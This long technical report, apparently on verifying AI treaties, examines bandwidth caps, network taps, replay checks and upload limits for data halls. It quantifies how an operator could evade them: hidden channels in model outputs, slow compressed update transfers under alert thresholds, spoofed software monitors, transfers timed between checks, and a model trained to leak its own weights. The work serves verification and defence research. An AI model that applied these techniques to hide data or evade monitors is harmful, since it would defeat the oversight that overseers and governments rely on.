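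Cankaya and colleagues estimate from earlier measurements by Rinberg and colleagues that the operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token in the answers sent to customers. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips that produces 400 million tokens per second could send out 40 Mb/s of hidden data. The operator controls the network beyond the tap, so it could collect the hidden bits from every customer's answer.

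At 40 Mb/s, the hidden channel could send an 8.12-gigabyte update in 27 minutes, but it reaches that speed only if all the chips serve users, which leaves none for training. If half of them trained instead, the channel would slow to 20 Mb/s and an update would take 54 minutes. In that time the 100,000 training chips could complete about 3,200 steps, more than the 2,000 that Douillard and colleagues tried with much smaller models. Joint training through this channel would therefore go beyond what has been tested, but it is not clearly impossible. The operator would also have to explain why 100,000 chips produced no answers.

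Exact replay would close the channel. Cankaya argues that the operator only has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these changes while the model is serving users. He has reproduced the rounding of a model with 4 billion weights in software, though slowly. DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results however it groups the requests, apparently with little loss of speed. Whether a large company could replay all its models exactly, across several generations of chips, remains to be shown.

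**What remains after cleaning.** The following table gives the estimated capacity of several hidden channels and the time each would need for one update:

| Hidden channel | Estimated rate | Time for 8.12 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Order of packets on a 100 Gb/s link, before cleaning | up to 1.1 Gb/s | 1 minute |
| Answers that do not replay exactly, 200,000 chips | 40 Mb/s | 27 minutes |
| Number of packets sent every 10 milliseconds | 1.9 kb/s | 13 months |
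| All channels after cleaning, 100,000 chips | 100 bits per second | 21 years |
| Faked hardware failures, 200,000 chips | about 1,000 bits per day | over 100,000 years |

The figure for packet order is a theoretical maximum, calculated here for the case where every packet belongs to a different connection. Cleaning packets one by one would not close this channel, so the warden has to do more. Cankaya and colleagues would remove most of the channel by giving every connection a fixed number of packets in each time window and sending them in a set order.

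The estimate of 100 bits per second comes from Cankaya's tap study, and he describes the numbers behind it as informed guesses at best. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the 40 Mb/s unless answers replay almost perfectly. A hall of 100,000 chips produces up to 200 million tokens per second, so at 100 bits per second the operator could hide no more than one bit in every two million tokens.

Joint training would be too slow even if the estimate of 100 bits per second were far too low, because it needs about a million times that rate. If the true figure were 10,000 times higher, at 1 Mb/s, each update would still take 18 hours. At 100 bits per second, even a 1.25-gigabyte LoRA update would take more than three years.

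Small secrets could still get out, as they could through radio leakage. At the same rate, sending a 4-kilobyte table of test results would take less than six minutes, so an operator could run forbidden experiments inside the hall and send out what it learned. Incoming data are also largely unrestricted, because users can write whatever they like and the device doesn't alter their questions. The operator could use these questions to send in instructions or new weights, and the verifier would have to detect this from the replayed answers, or from chips that were busy without producing answers.

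## Laboratory prototypes of caps and taps

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a simple monitor for the traffic between AI machines and tested whether it could distinguish training from serving users. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the cap calculations for pods of 128 chips, supervised the project, so it is more a practical trial of his proposal than an independent check on it.

### The two-machine test

The test ran on two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model. A single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link joined the machines. A program on each machine read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database, which raised an alert when traffic crossed a threshold.

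For ordinary training, Sarbakysh and Moskvin split each model's weights across all four chips. No chip held the whole model, so at every step the chips had to fetch the missing weights from each other and then combine their gradients. For serving, the researchers sent requests at a steady rate to models that generate text, images or video.

| Workload | Model | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|---|
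| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B, and a mixture-of-experts model of 3.7 billion weights | 2–3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training | Llama 3.1 8B | spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s, nothing in between |
| Writing text | Llama 2 70B | about 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Generating five-second videos | Wan2.2 | bursts below 1 MB/s, with long gaps |

The testers set one alert at 1 MB/s and another at 2 gigabytes in an hour. They chose both thresholds from graphs of these same runs, so the thresholds unsurprisingly separate the runs. A fairer test would fix the thresholds first and then apply them to workloads the testers had not seen.

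The serving figures also come from a light load. In the published comparison of text, images and video, the text model received one request every two seconds and answered each with about 500 words, so its two chips together produced roughly 330 tokens per second. If the 10 KB/s average comes from the same request rate, each token took up about 30 bytes. At that size, four current chips, each producing up to 10,000 tokens per second, could send 1.2 MB/s and set off the alert.

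Image generation came closer to the limits than the graph suggests. It sent one image every two seconds at 700 KB/s, or about 1.4 MB per image. An honest service that kept up this rate would stay under the rate threshold but exceed the hourly one, because it would send 2.5 GB in an hour.

### What the DiLoCo result leaves open

To imitate an evader, Sarbakysh and Moskvin had each machine train its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B and exchange updates every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still produced large spikes that easily triggered the alert.

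At 16 bits per weight, one update of this model is 16 gigabytes, so the whole run can have included at most about six exchanges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that training progress held up, but they give no scores. They also don't explain why exchanging updates every 500 steps cut traffic by a factor of only about 100. If both runs had the same number of steps, each exchange moved about five times as much data as an ordinary step.

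This evader sent each update as fast as the link allowed, without trying to hide. A more careful one would send the same data slowly and steadily. At just under 1 MB/s, sending 100 gigabytes takes about 28 hours, or about 14 if that total counts both directions. Staying under the hourly limit as well would take about 50 hours. Ordinary training moved its 10 terabytes in about 83 minutes at 2 GB/s, so evading the limits would delay a run of this size by a day or two.

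Compression would remove most of that delay. With Covenant-72B's 73-fold compression, the test run would have had to send at most 1.4 gigabytes, which is less than the monitor allows in one hour.

A larger model and a longer run make evasion harder because both increase the total data to send. The next table compares the test run with a three-month run of Llama 3.1 405B at Meta's pace of 6.2 seconds per step. It assumes that each pod holds a full copy of the model and exchanges updates every 500 steps. The times are simple calculations that cover only sending the updates.

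| Run | Data sent by each side | At 1 MB/s | At 2 GB per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test run, uncompressed | 100 GB | 28 hours | 50 hours |
| Test run, compressed 73-fold | 1.4 GB | 23 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Llama 405B, uncompressed | 2,000 TB | 65 years | 116 years |
| Llama 405B, compressed 73-fold | 28 TB | 11 months | 19 months |

Uncompressed updates are impractical at this scale. With compression, the run would take about four times as long as normal under the rate limit and six or seven times as long under the hourly limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable limit to slow training by roughly a factor of 100, but their own thresholds would slow this run much less. Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mb/s is one-eighth of that rate limit and would make the same run take about seven years.

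The last row combines an interval and a compression factor from different experiments. The same two machines would be enough to test the combination, because a compressed update of the 8-billion-weight model is about 220 megabytes and crosses a 1 MB/s link in under four minutes. The test would need an enforced cap and a comparison of the finished models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin judge that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but their published measurements come from runs that only triggered alerts.

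### The limits its builders admit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" because the monitor is software on the operator's own machines, and an average developer could make it report false numbers. They suggest that security hardware in the machines could sign the readings. The signatures would have to show that nobody altered the numbers and that the monitor covers every link between the machines. Their own monitor did not cover every link.

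They also warn that an evader could time transfers to fall between the rate alert's checks. At full speed the link can carry 2 gigabytes in about 0.16 seconds, so detection depends mostly on the alert on total volume. An enforced cap would avoid the problem because it limits traffic even between checks.

The boundary in the test ran between two machines with two chips each, far fewer than in a pod or in a sealed hall, which might hold 100,000. In large services, one copy of a model runs on dozens of chips or more. Some services, such as DeepSeek's, use one group of chips to read questions and another to write answers. The first group has to send the second its stored intermediate results, which for Llama 3.1 405B come to about half a megabyte per token. A 1 MB/s cap between the two groups would let through the results for only about two tokens per second. Cankaya would draw the boundary around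 a few hundred chips so that these transfers stay inside it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list other workloads they left out, including scientific computing such as weather simulation and the small experiments that take up many of a developer's chips. They consider the basic mechanism sound and expect the software to take a couple of person-weeks to install. The software version could be useful as a voluntary measure between parties with some trust in each other. Between rival states, the cap would have to be in hardware that the operator can't reprogram.

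### Amodo's and Ulyssean's hardware

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, built a limiter in 2026 that caps the traffic of one tray, a removable unit of a server rack. The limiter runs on data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors and memory. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider this work a success and cite it as support for their own, but they give no speeds or test results. They also cite physical taps that Ulyssean, another developer of verification prototypes, built in 2025 and others that Amodo built in 2026.

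A DPU is a natural place for a limiter because it sits between the server and the network. NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* describes routing software that runs on the processors of its BlueField DPUs instead of on the server. An operator who controlled only the server could not simply switch off a limiter on the DPU. But anyone who controls the DPU's software can change the limit, so the verifier would have to load that software and guard the DPU.

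Amodo has published much more about the hashing that a tap needs. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* reports bench tests of whether ordinary hardware can fingerprint every packet on a 400 Gb/s link. Such a link carries 595 million packets per second if they are the smallest Ethernet allows, or about 32 million if they are an ordinary 1,500 bytes.

The fingerprints have to be long enough that two different packets don't match by accident. For fingerprints of b bits, the first accidental match comes on average after this many packets:

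packets before the first match = √(π × 2ᵇ ÷ 2)

For 64 bits that is about 5.4 billion packets, which the link could carry in nine seconds. For 128 bits the link would need more than 1,200 years, so Amodo set 128 bits as the minimum.

One server with 32 processor cores kept up with nearly the full 400 Gb/s at packet sizes of 1,500 bytes and above, using either of two fast functions, AES-GMAC or SipHash. At 512 bytes it fell somewhat short, and at 64 bytes it lost many packets, although the machine producing the traffic couldn't fill the link either. Lost packets leave gaps in the record, and an operator could create such gaps deliberately by flooding a tap with tiny packets, unless the agreement set a minimum packet size.

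The test also spread the traffic over many addresses, which let the server share the work among its cores. If all the packets had belonged to one connection, they would have gone to a single core and overloaded it. Amodo wants to find out whether real data centre traffic is spread as widely.

The BlueField-3, an Nvidia DPU, did worse than the server. Its 16 general-purpose cores were too slow for any of the functions. Its encryption circuits levelled off at 162 Gb/s, because each packet had to pass through the card's memory twice. That is too slow for a 400 Gb/s link, though it would be fast enough for one direction of a 100 Gb/s link at the edge of a data centre.

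The speed tests don't settle a security problem with AES-GMAC and SipHash, which both use a secret key. Amodo sees the key as a benefit because only the verifier's device could then produce a valid fingerprint. In Cankaya's design, however, the operator recomputes each fingerprint to make sure that the tap leaks nothing, so it would need the key too. Neither function is designed to stop someone who has the key from constructing a different message with the same fingerprint. BLAKE3, the tested function that needs no key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets.

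Amodo doubts that a whole server per link is acceptable where a verifier has to hash 10,000 links or more, and plans to try programmable chips (FPGAs) instead. The edge of a hall would need far fewer servers. With one server for each direction of a link, the two links Cankaya estimates for a site of 200,000 chips would need four servers, and his cautious allowance of 150 links would need about 300.

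None of these tests joined a tap to a replay check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot under construction that would combine taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with DiFR, which re-runs a model's answers and allows for small rounding differences. Amodo is also testing whether splitters leave enough light on real links at today's speeds, which Cankaya lists among the main open questions for taps inside a hall.

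According to the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a packet-hashing tap, Amodo graded 17 pieces of engineering that taps and replay checks need and found only four active. Most of the others were not started or not on track. The category counts add up to 18, not 17, so the exact figures are unreliable.

### Four ways to enforce a cap

**Slower transceivers.** The simplest cap is a transceiver whose top speed is the limit. It needs no settings and no software that either side has to trust, and an inspector can check it by reading the model number. But transceivers come in only a few standard speeds. The slowest fibre transceivers in wide use run at 100 Mb/s, or 12.5 MB/s. That is 100 times Scher and Thiergart's cap for a pod, and nearly the 13.1 MB/s they estimate low-communication training needs. Copper Ethernet can run at 10 Mb/s, close to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's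 threshold. The standard speeds fit better at the edge of a hall. A hall of 100,000 chips that needs 66 MB/s for compact text could use a single 1 Gb/s transceiver, which allows about twice that.

A slow transceiver also delays model loading. Scher and Thiergart's two-speed switch would solve that, but the verifier would have to watch it closely whenever the fast side is open.

**A verified switch.** An electronic network switch can limit each port to a rate the two sides agree on, and the limit can be changed later. Commercial equipment already has similar functions. Broadcom (2026) lists hardware traffic shaping and per-port rate limits among the features of its Thor Ultra network card, which it offers for keeping customers separate on shared machines. The verifier would have to be sure that the device obeys its settings. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip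 by altering only the trace elements in its silicon. This left the layout unchanged and would have been hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

**An inline limiter.** A separate box on the line can do one job and nothing else. The usual method works like a tank that fills at the capped rate. Each packet draws off its own size, and when the tank is empty the next packet has to wait. Over any period of t seconds:

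data passed ≤ size of the tank + cap × t

A large burst allowance lets an honest operator send data in short bursts but lets an evader send almost no extra data over several months. Under Lucid Computing's one-minute average, up to 7.5 gigabytes could pass at once, but the line could then carry no more data for the rest of the minute.

Lucid suggests that each side could build its own limiter and place the two in series. Traffic then moves at the lower of the two rates, so the verifier can rely on its own limiter without trusting the operator's. If the traffic is encrypted before it reaches the limiters, neither can read it. However, the second limiter adds another device that can break and cut off the pod.

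The box works best if the line carries only questions and answers. Under Lucid's design, web searches, code execution and other tools would run outside the pod, and their results would come back as new requests. Lucid calls this the heaviest burden on developers, especially those who debug or install software inside the pod. The company plans to build a proof of concept and let others attack it at a partner's cluster.

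A **one-way link** controls the direction of data instead of its speed. In Cankaya's version, the sending device has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving device has a sensor but no laser. Splitters on the fibre let the operator check that no light travels backwards. He proposes it for the line that carries the verifier's challenges into the replay room. A hall could use the same arrangement for loading models, with a fast line in and a slow one out. The sender would get no confirmation that the data arrived, so it would have to add error-correcting data or send the files more than once.

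A fast incoming line would still need a trusted server to check each model, because the line would suit reinforcement learning. The choice between the other three depends mostly on the number of links. For a few lines at the hall's edge, where the cap can be close to a standard speed, verifier-owned transceivers seem the easiest to trust. Hundreds of pods with caps of 1 Mb/s would need limiters or switches, since no standard fibre transceiver is that slow.

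### What a hall-scale test would have to measure

Cankaya wants the first demonstration to be a retrofit of a site that only serves users. Its most basic result would be a record of the traffic crossing the boundary on each link, in each direction, over several weeks. Cankaya had to guess at this traffic when he priced his taps. The record would have to separate answers from backups, equipment reports, software updates and model loading, because a cap has to leave room for all of them unless the operator moves them elsewhere.

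The test would also have to last long enough to count rare false alarms. If each of the 781 pods in a hall of 100,000 chips has an hourly limit, the monitors make almost 19,000 checks a day, and a false alarm in one check out of 1,000 would mean about 19 investigations a day. Running two machines for a few hours can't show whether the false alarm rate is that high. For an enforced cap, the test would instead have to measure how long users wait at the busiest times.

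A team of attackers should then try to train across the boundary with the cap switched on, compressing their updates and sending them at a steady rate. They should compare three runs of equal length: one pod training alone, two pods joined across the capped line, and two pods joined by a fast line. If the pods on the capped line produce no better a model than the single pod, the cap works against that method. The attackers would have to repeat the test with reinforcement learning, with LoRA, and with models of several sizes, since results at 8 billion weights are weak evidence for results at 400 billion.

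For taps, the figures to publish are the share of packets the equipment missed and the share of outgoing data a replay could explain. Cankaya asks how complete that explanation can be, since much of the traffic on such links is unrelated to answering users. The attackers could also hide a working fibre in the building without telling the inspectors, and time how long the inspectors take to find it.

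## Link limits, taps and multi-site training already in use

Laboratory tests of caps and taps are still small, but companies and governments already run similar equipment at full scale for other purposes. The existing measure most like a cap is a limit on uploads, which protects a model from theft.

### Upload limits against theft

Ryan Greenblatt described upload limits in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. The weights of a large model take up far more space than most secrets, so a company could try to limit the data its servers send out over the model's whole life to less than the model's size. A thief who controlled every machine in the building still could not send out a full copy over the data link.

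Users' answers have to fit under the same limit. A common rule for efficient training calls for about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 8.1 trillion tokens for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If the model then wrote as many tokens for users, the answers would come to 17 terabytes at 17 bits per token, about 21 times the size of the model. Greenblatt would shrink them as follows:

1. An outer data centre receives the question and passes it to an inner one, which alone holds the valuable model.
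2. The valuable model writes the answer.
3. The inner data centre compresses the answer with the help of a weaker model, which the company can afford to lose.
4. The outer data centre has a copy of the weaker model and uses it to restore the answer.

The method works because predictable tokens take up little space. If the weaker model gives a token the probability p, encoding it takes about −log₂(p) bits. A token with a probability of 90 per cent needs 0.15 bits, and one at 1 per cent needs 6.6 bits. Greenblatt thinks an average of 0.1 bits per token is plausible, though he calls himself "radically uncertain". At that rate the 8.1 trillion tokens would shrink to about 100 gigabytes, an eighth of the model's size.

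A thief who could compress the weights to one bit each would need only about 50 gigabytes, roughly half of what the limit lets the line carry. But Greenblatt expects users to notice if someone altered that many answers. The company could also reorder the model's neurons at random from time to time. This wouldn't change the answers, but pieces of the model stolen before and after a reordering wouldn't fit together.

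The building in Greenblatt's plan resembles a sealed hall, with one entrance, thick concrete walls and a metal cage to block radio signals. Guards search everyone who leaves. Splitters on the outgoing fibres feed several independent counters, and the cables can't carry data above a set rate, in case the counters fail. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, gave the plan a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and upload limits a 60 per cent chance of being at least a useful line of defence. Roy Rinberg and four co-authors took up the idea two years later, with published code and a live demonstration.

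### Anthropic's controls on outgoing data

In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic put into use limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold model weights, as described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Unusual traffic can also reveal a theft in progress, which security systems can then block. Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and did not publish the rate. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would struggle to finish before someone noticed. It might eventually have to disconnect the machines that hold the weights from outside networks altogether.

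The first benefit of setting the limits was a better inventory, because Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its own systems. It reported that this work improved its ability to detect attacks. If an operator with every reason to know its own network learned something from the work, a verifier should expect the first list of links at any hall to contain honest mistakes.

The controls offer little evidence about how such limits would work against a hostile operator, because Anthropic sets them and can loosen them. It reserved the right to switch off the whole package if the model turned out not to need it. The package also isn't designed to stop states that target the company, or employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Under an agreement between rival governments, the suspect could be both a state and an insider. The policy behind the controls is voluntary,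 and Anthropic had revised it to version 3.1 by April 2026. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin still listed the limits among Anthropic's security measures.

### Why a limit against theft may not stop training

Stolen weights have to cross the boundary once, while the updates of a shared training run have to cross it again and again. In the worked Llama example, each compressed update is a hundredth of the model's size and has to cross every 620 seconds. Sending one therefore takes a hundredth of the time that a thief needs for the whole model, and the slowdown follows from that:

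slowdown = time to steal the model ÷ 17 hours

| What the cap achieves against a thief | Cap | Time to send one update | Slowdown of shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy takes 1 day | 9.4 MB/s | 14 minutes | 1.4 times |
| A full copy takes 30 days | 310 KB/s | 7 hours | 42 times |
| A copy at 1 bit per weight takes 30 days | 20 KB/s | 5 days | 670 times |

The first row might be enough for a company whose security staff can react within hours, and it would hardly affect a training run shared between sites. The last row would satisfy both aims.

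In other ways the verifier's task is easier than that of a company trying to prevent model theft. The company has to react before the first copy is complete. A three-month shared run would send about 100 terabytes out of the hall, roughly 125 times the size of the model, so the verifier has many chances to notice it.

Greenblatt's compression could also make a cap workable at the edge of a large hall. In the Llama example, the answers from a hall of 100,000 chips take up 13 MB/s at 17 bits per token, as much as the training updates need, but only about 80 KB/s at 0.1 bits. An outgoing cap at that level would slow shared training by a factor of almost 170. The verifier wouldn't have to trust the compression, because an operator who failed to compress would run out of capacity. Faster serving would reduce the gain. At Cankaya's estimate of 200 million tokens per second for a hall of this size,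 the compressed answers would need 2.5 MB/s, and the cap would slow the run only about fivefold. Nobody has shown that a commercial service can reach 0.1 bits per token.

Other defences against theft fail when the operator is the adversary. Reordering the neurons, for example, does not help because the operator knows the new order. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to limit how much data a thief can hide in a model's answers. The method estimates how likely the declared model is to have honestly produced each token. It covers tampered serving software, but not a model trained to give away its own weights. A hostile operator could train such a model, so the verifier would also have to control which models the hall may run.

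### Taps at stock exchanges

Financial exchanges already record traffic at the speeds needed at the edge of a data hall. Trading firms rent space next to an exchange's computers because a tiny delay can make them lose a trade, and regulators want a complete record of who sent which order when. Cankaya reports that Deutsche Börse, the German exchange, has disclosed using dozens of programmable taps from Arista Networks to capture all of this traffic. Other commercial taps record 100 Gb/s or more without losing packets, and the records must be reliable enough to use in legal disputes under US and European trading rules.

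One of these devices, the LDA NeoTap X, timestamps packets to within 100 trillionths of a second and stores 60 terabytes. Traffic at a full 100 Gb/s would fill that storage in 80 minutes, which is one reason the designs for AI halls keep only fingerprints. Such precise timestamps would be a liability in a hall because each second has ten billion possible values at this resolution, so a timestamp could encode 33 bits of data.

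Cankaya concludes that parties that distrust each other already operate network taps successfully. The experience of trading exchanges supports this for the recording itself. But an exchange runs its own network, and a trader gains little from a line that bypasses the tap, because an order counts only when it reaches the exchange. The operator of a sealed hall would gain a great deal from such a line and owns the building it would run through. An exchange can also read the orders it records, and a regulator can punish a trader who cheats, whereas rival governments have no such authority above them.

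Cankaya also lists court-ordered interception of phone and internet traffic as a precedent. It comes closer in one respect, since an outside authority gets data from a network that someone else owns. But the suspect is normally a customer, not the company that runs the network.

### Equipment for classified networks and nuclear inspections

Governments have approved some network hardware to handle their own secrets. Cankaya cites the SDoT network card from the German firm Infodas, which is approved for German, EU and NATO information up to SECRET. The card uses a programmable chip that leaves the factory without its final function. Staff load the circuit design later in a secure facility, so a saboteur at the factory would not know which parts of the chip to attack. The approval shows that a state and its allies can trust a card when they control the last steps of its production. A rival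 state would have no reason to trust the same card, so Cankaya's designs give each side its own processor and let both sides watch the results.

Nuclear arms control offers a better parallel when the host is hostile. CIVET, a warhead inspection system, uses simple hardware that both sides can examine to analyse radiation measurements, and gives the inspectors only a yes or a no. It is a closer precedent for the room where trusted machines re-run recorded work than for the tap itself. A warhead inspection checks one object at a time, whereas the equipment in a hall would have to handle millions of answers a day and run a large model to check even a sample of them.

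Rival countries have also let each other's inspectors into their nuclear sites. Rahman cites the short-notice inspections that the United States and Russia carried out after 2011, up to 18 a year. An AI agreement would require more, because equipment on the data links would stay in the building between visits.

### Training across several campuses

A low cap on links between sites would interfere with multi-site training, which AI companies already use. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) report in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centres. They attribute the trend towards multi-site training to limits at single sites, such as power supply, building permits and construction time.

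Three of Google's sites in Iowa and Nebraska lie about 24 kilometres apart, and a fourth is about 80 kilometres away. In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected the four to form a training cluster of about a gigawatt by 2026, and described a similar group of three campuses around Columbus, Ohio. They also reported that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to connect very large campuses across the United States. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,100 kilometres apart, over a dedicated fibre network.

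Larger networks look feasible in theory. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov that outlines a network of 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in total.

Longer links add more delay, because light in fibre covers about 208,000 kilometres per second. A round trip takes under a millisecond over 80 kilometres, about 11 milliseconds over 1,100 kilometres, and 43 milliseconds between the US coasts. Patel and colleagues thought the coast-to-coast delay would be hard to overcome in ordinary training.

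Ordinary training also needs a lot of bandwidth. With the Llama figures, two halls of 100,000 chips would exchange 812 gigabytes about once a second, or roughly 6.5 terabits per second (Tb/s) in each direction. One pair of fibres with modern long-distance equipment can carry that much. This rate is about 12,000 times the 66 MB/s that a hall of this size would need for compact text, so a single cap high enough to permit this link would be too high to restrict an undeclared one.

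Permitted training across sites may need less bandwidth in future. Patel and colleagues saw a shift towards methods in which sites don't wait for each other, and Google's later training run across four US regions used links of only 2 to 5 Gb/s. Such links would be cheaper to tap, but permitted traffic would then look much more like the traffic of someone evading the limits.

### Banning, sealing or tapping the links between sites

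A ban on fast links out of a hall would be the easiest option to verify, since any such link would be a violation. Halls that only serve users would lose little, because their copies of a model work independently. If the agreement permits large training runs, a ban would limit each run to what one site can hold, which some governments might want. It would affect companies unevenly, though. A company that had spread a gigawatt over four neighbouring sites could no longer use most of that capacity in a single run, while a rival with the same power on one campus would lose nothing.

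**Sealing both ends as one site** would keep the link in use. The verifier would treat the two halls and the cable between them as a single sealed hall and apply the caps only to lines that leave the pair. The cable would be the weak point, because an operator could open it somewhere along the route and connect a hidden site. Guards can walk a cable route inside a building several times a day, but they could hardly do that for a route of 1,100 kilometres.

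Encryption could replace most of those patrols. The operator would encrypt its data as usual, and the verifier's own device would encrypt it again before it left each hall. A hidden site along the route couldn't remove the outer layer without the verifier's keys, and the devices would reject any data it inserted. The verifier would see only data that the operator had already encrypted. Inspectors could then concentrate on the two buildings, but the operator would have to accept a rival's equipment on a link that its training run depends on. In ordinary training, a failure there would stop both halls.

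Tapping the link allows a simpler check than replaying the work. With a tap at each end, the verifier can test whether every packet that arrives at one hall was sent from the other. A hidden site that took part in the training run would have to send updates into one of the halls, and those packets would have no match at the far end. This check would miss a site that only received data, so an operator could still export a model over the cable unless the outer layer of encryption prevented it.

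Matching packets doesn't show whether the run is permitted. To check that, the verifier would need the packets' contents, which at 6.5 Tb/s amount to about 70 petabytes a day. The taps could instead keep a random sample of 0.01 per cent, or 7 terabytes a day, which is the share Cankaya suggests for links inside a hall. Alternatively, the operator could recreate the data when challenged, but the copy would have to be identical in every bit to match a fingerprint. Cankaya describes this option as more speculative.

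Known techniques look sufficient to seal two or three large sites as one and match the packets at both ends of each link between them. A company with dozens of linked sites would need inspectors at all of them, because a hidden line into any one would give access to the whole network.

### Bandwidth figures in export rules

The US government has already tried to restrict AI chips by the speed of their links. In October 2022 it banned the sale to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. The data rate limit was 600 GB/s, counting both directions. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with 400 GB/s links, which it could legally sell there.

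Buyers still trained large models despite the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 the US government dropped the bandwidth condition. The new rules required a licence based on a chip's processing power alone, or on its processing power relative to its size.

This is a failure of one particular limit. At 400 GB/s, an H800 could exchange data more than a million times as fast as Scher and Thiergart would allow for a whole pod of 128 chips. The episode shows that a manufacturer will quickly design a product to sit just below a published threshold, but also that it can sell AI chips with deliberately slower links in large numbers, which is encouraging for proposals that build the limit into the chip.

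### How other rules define a cluster

Rules that require companies to report large computing clusters use bandwidth to decide which chips count as part of the same cluster. The US government proposed one such rule under an executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025. The proposed rule covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100 chips, and whose chips were connected by links faster than 300 Gb/s. MIRI's draft treaty sets the link-speed threshold at 25 Gb/s.

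The next table compares these figures with the 13.1 MB/s that compressed updates need in the Llama example:

| Rule or proposal | Link speed in each direction | Compared with what the updates need |
|---|---|---|
| US export rule, 2022 (per chip) | 300 GB/s | 23,000 times as much |
| US reporting rule, proposed | 37.5 GB/s | 2,900 times as much |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 3.1 GB/s | 240 times as much |
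| Scher and Thiergart's cap (per pod) | 0.125 MB/s | about a hundredth |

The first three figures are far too high to serve as caps.

Rahman identifies another gap in these rules, which measure a cluster's size only by its computing power. Fifty older A100 chips have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s, the registration threshold in MIRI's draft, but more than three times as much memory. Each unregistered site could therefore hold a model of about 240 billion weights. Adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would cut that to about 91 billion, and an evader would then need roughly five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Ordinary research workstations and single servers with eight chips would stay exempt.

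Inspectors can verify memory more easily than bandwidth. They can count the chips and look up how much memory each one has, but an operator can plug in another cable after the inspectors leave and change a link's speed.

Recent US legislation also focuses on the chips themselves. According to Rahman, the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports. He wants a similar programme for unauthorised training runs, since an operation spread over hundreds of sites needs many workers, any of whom could report it.
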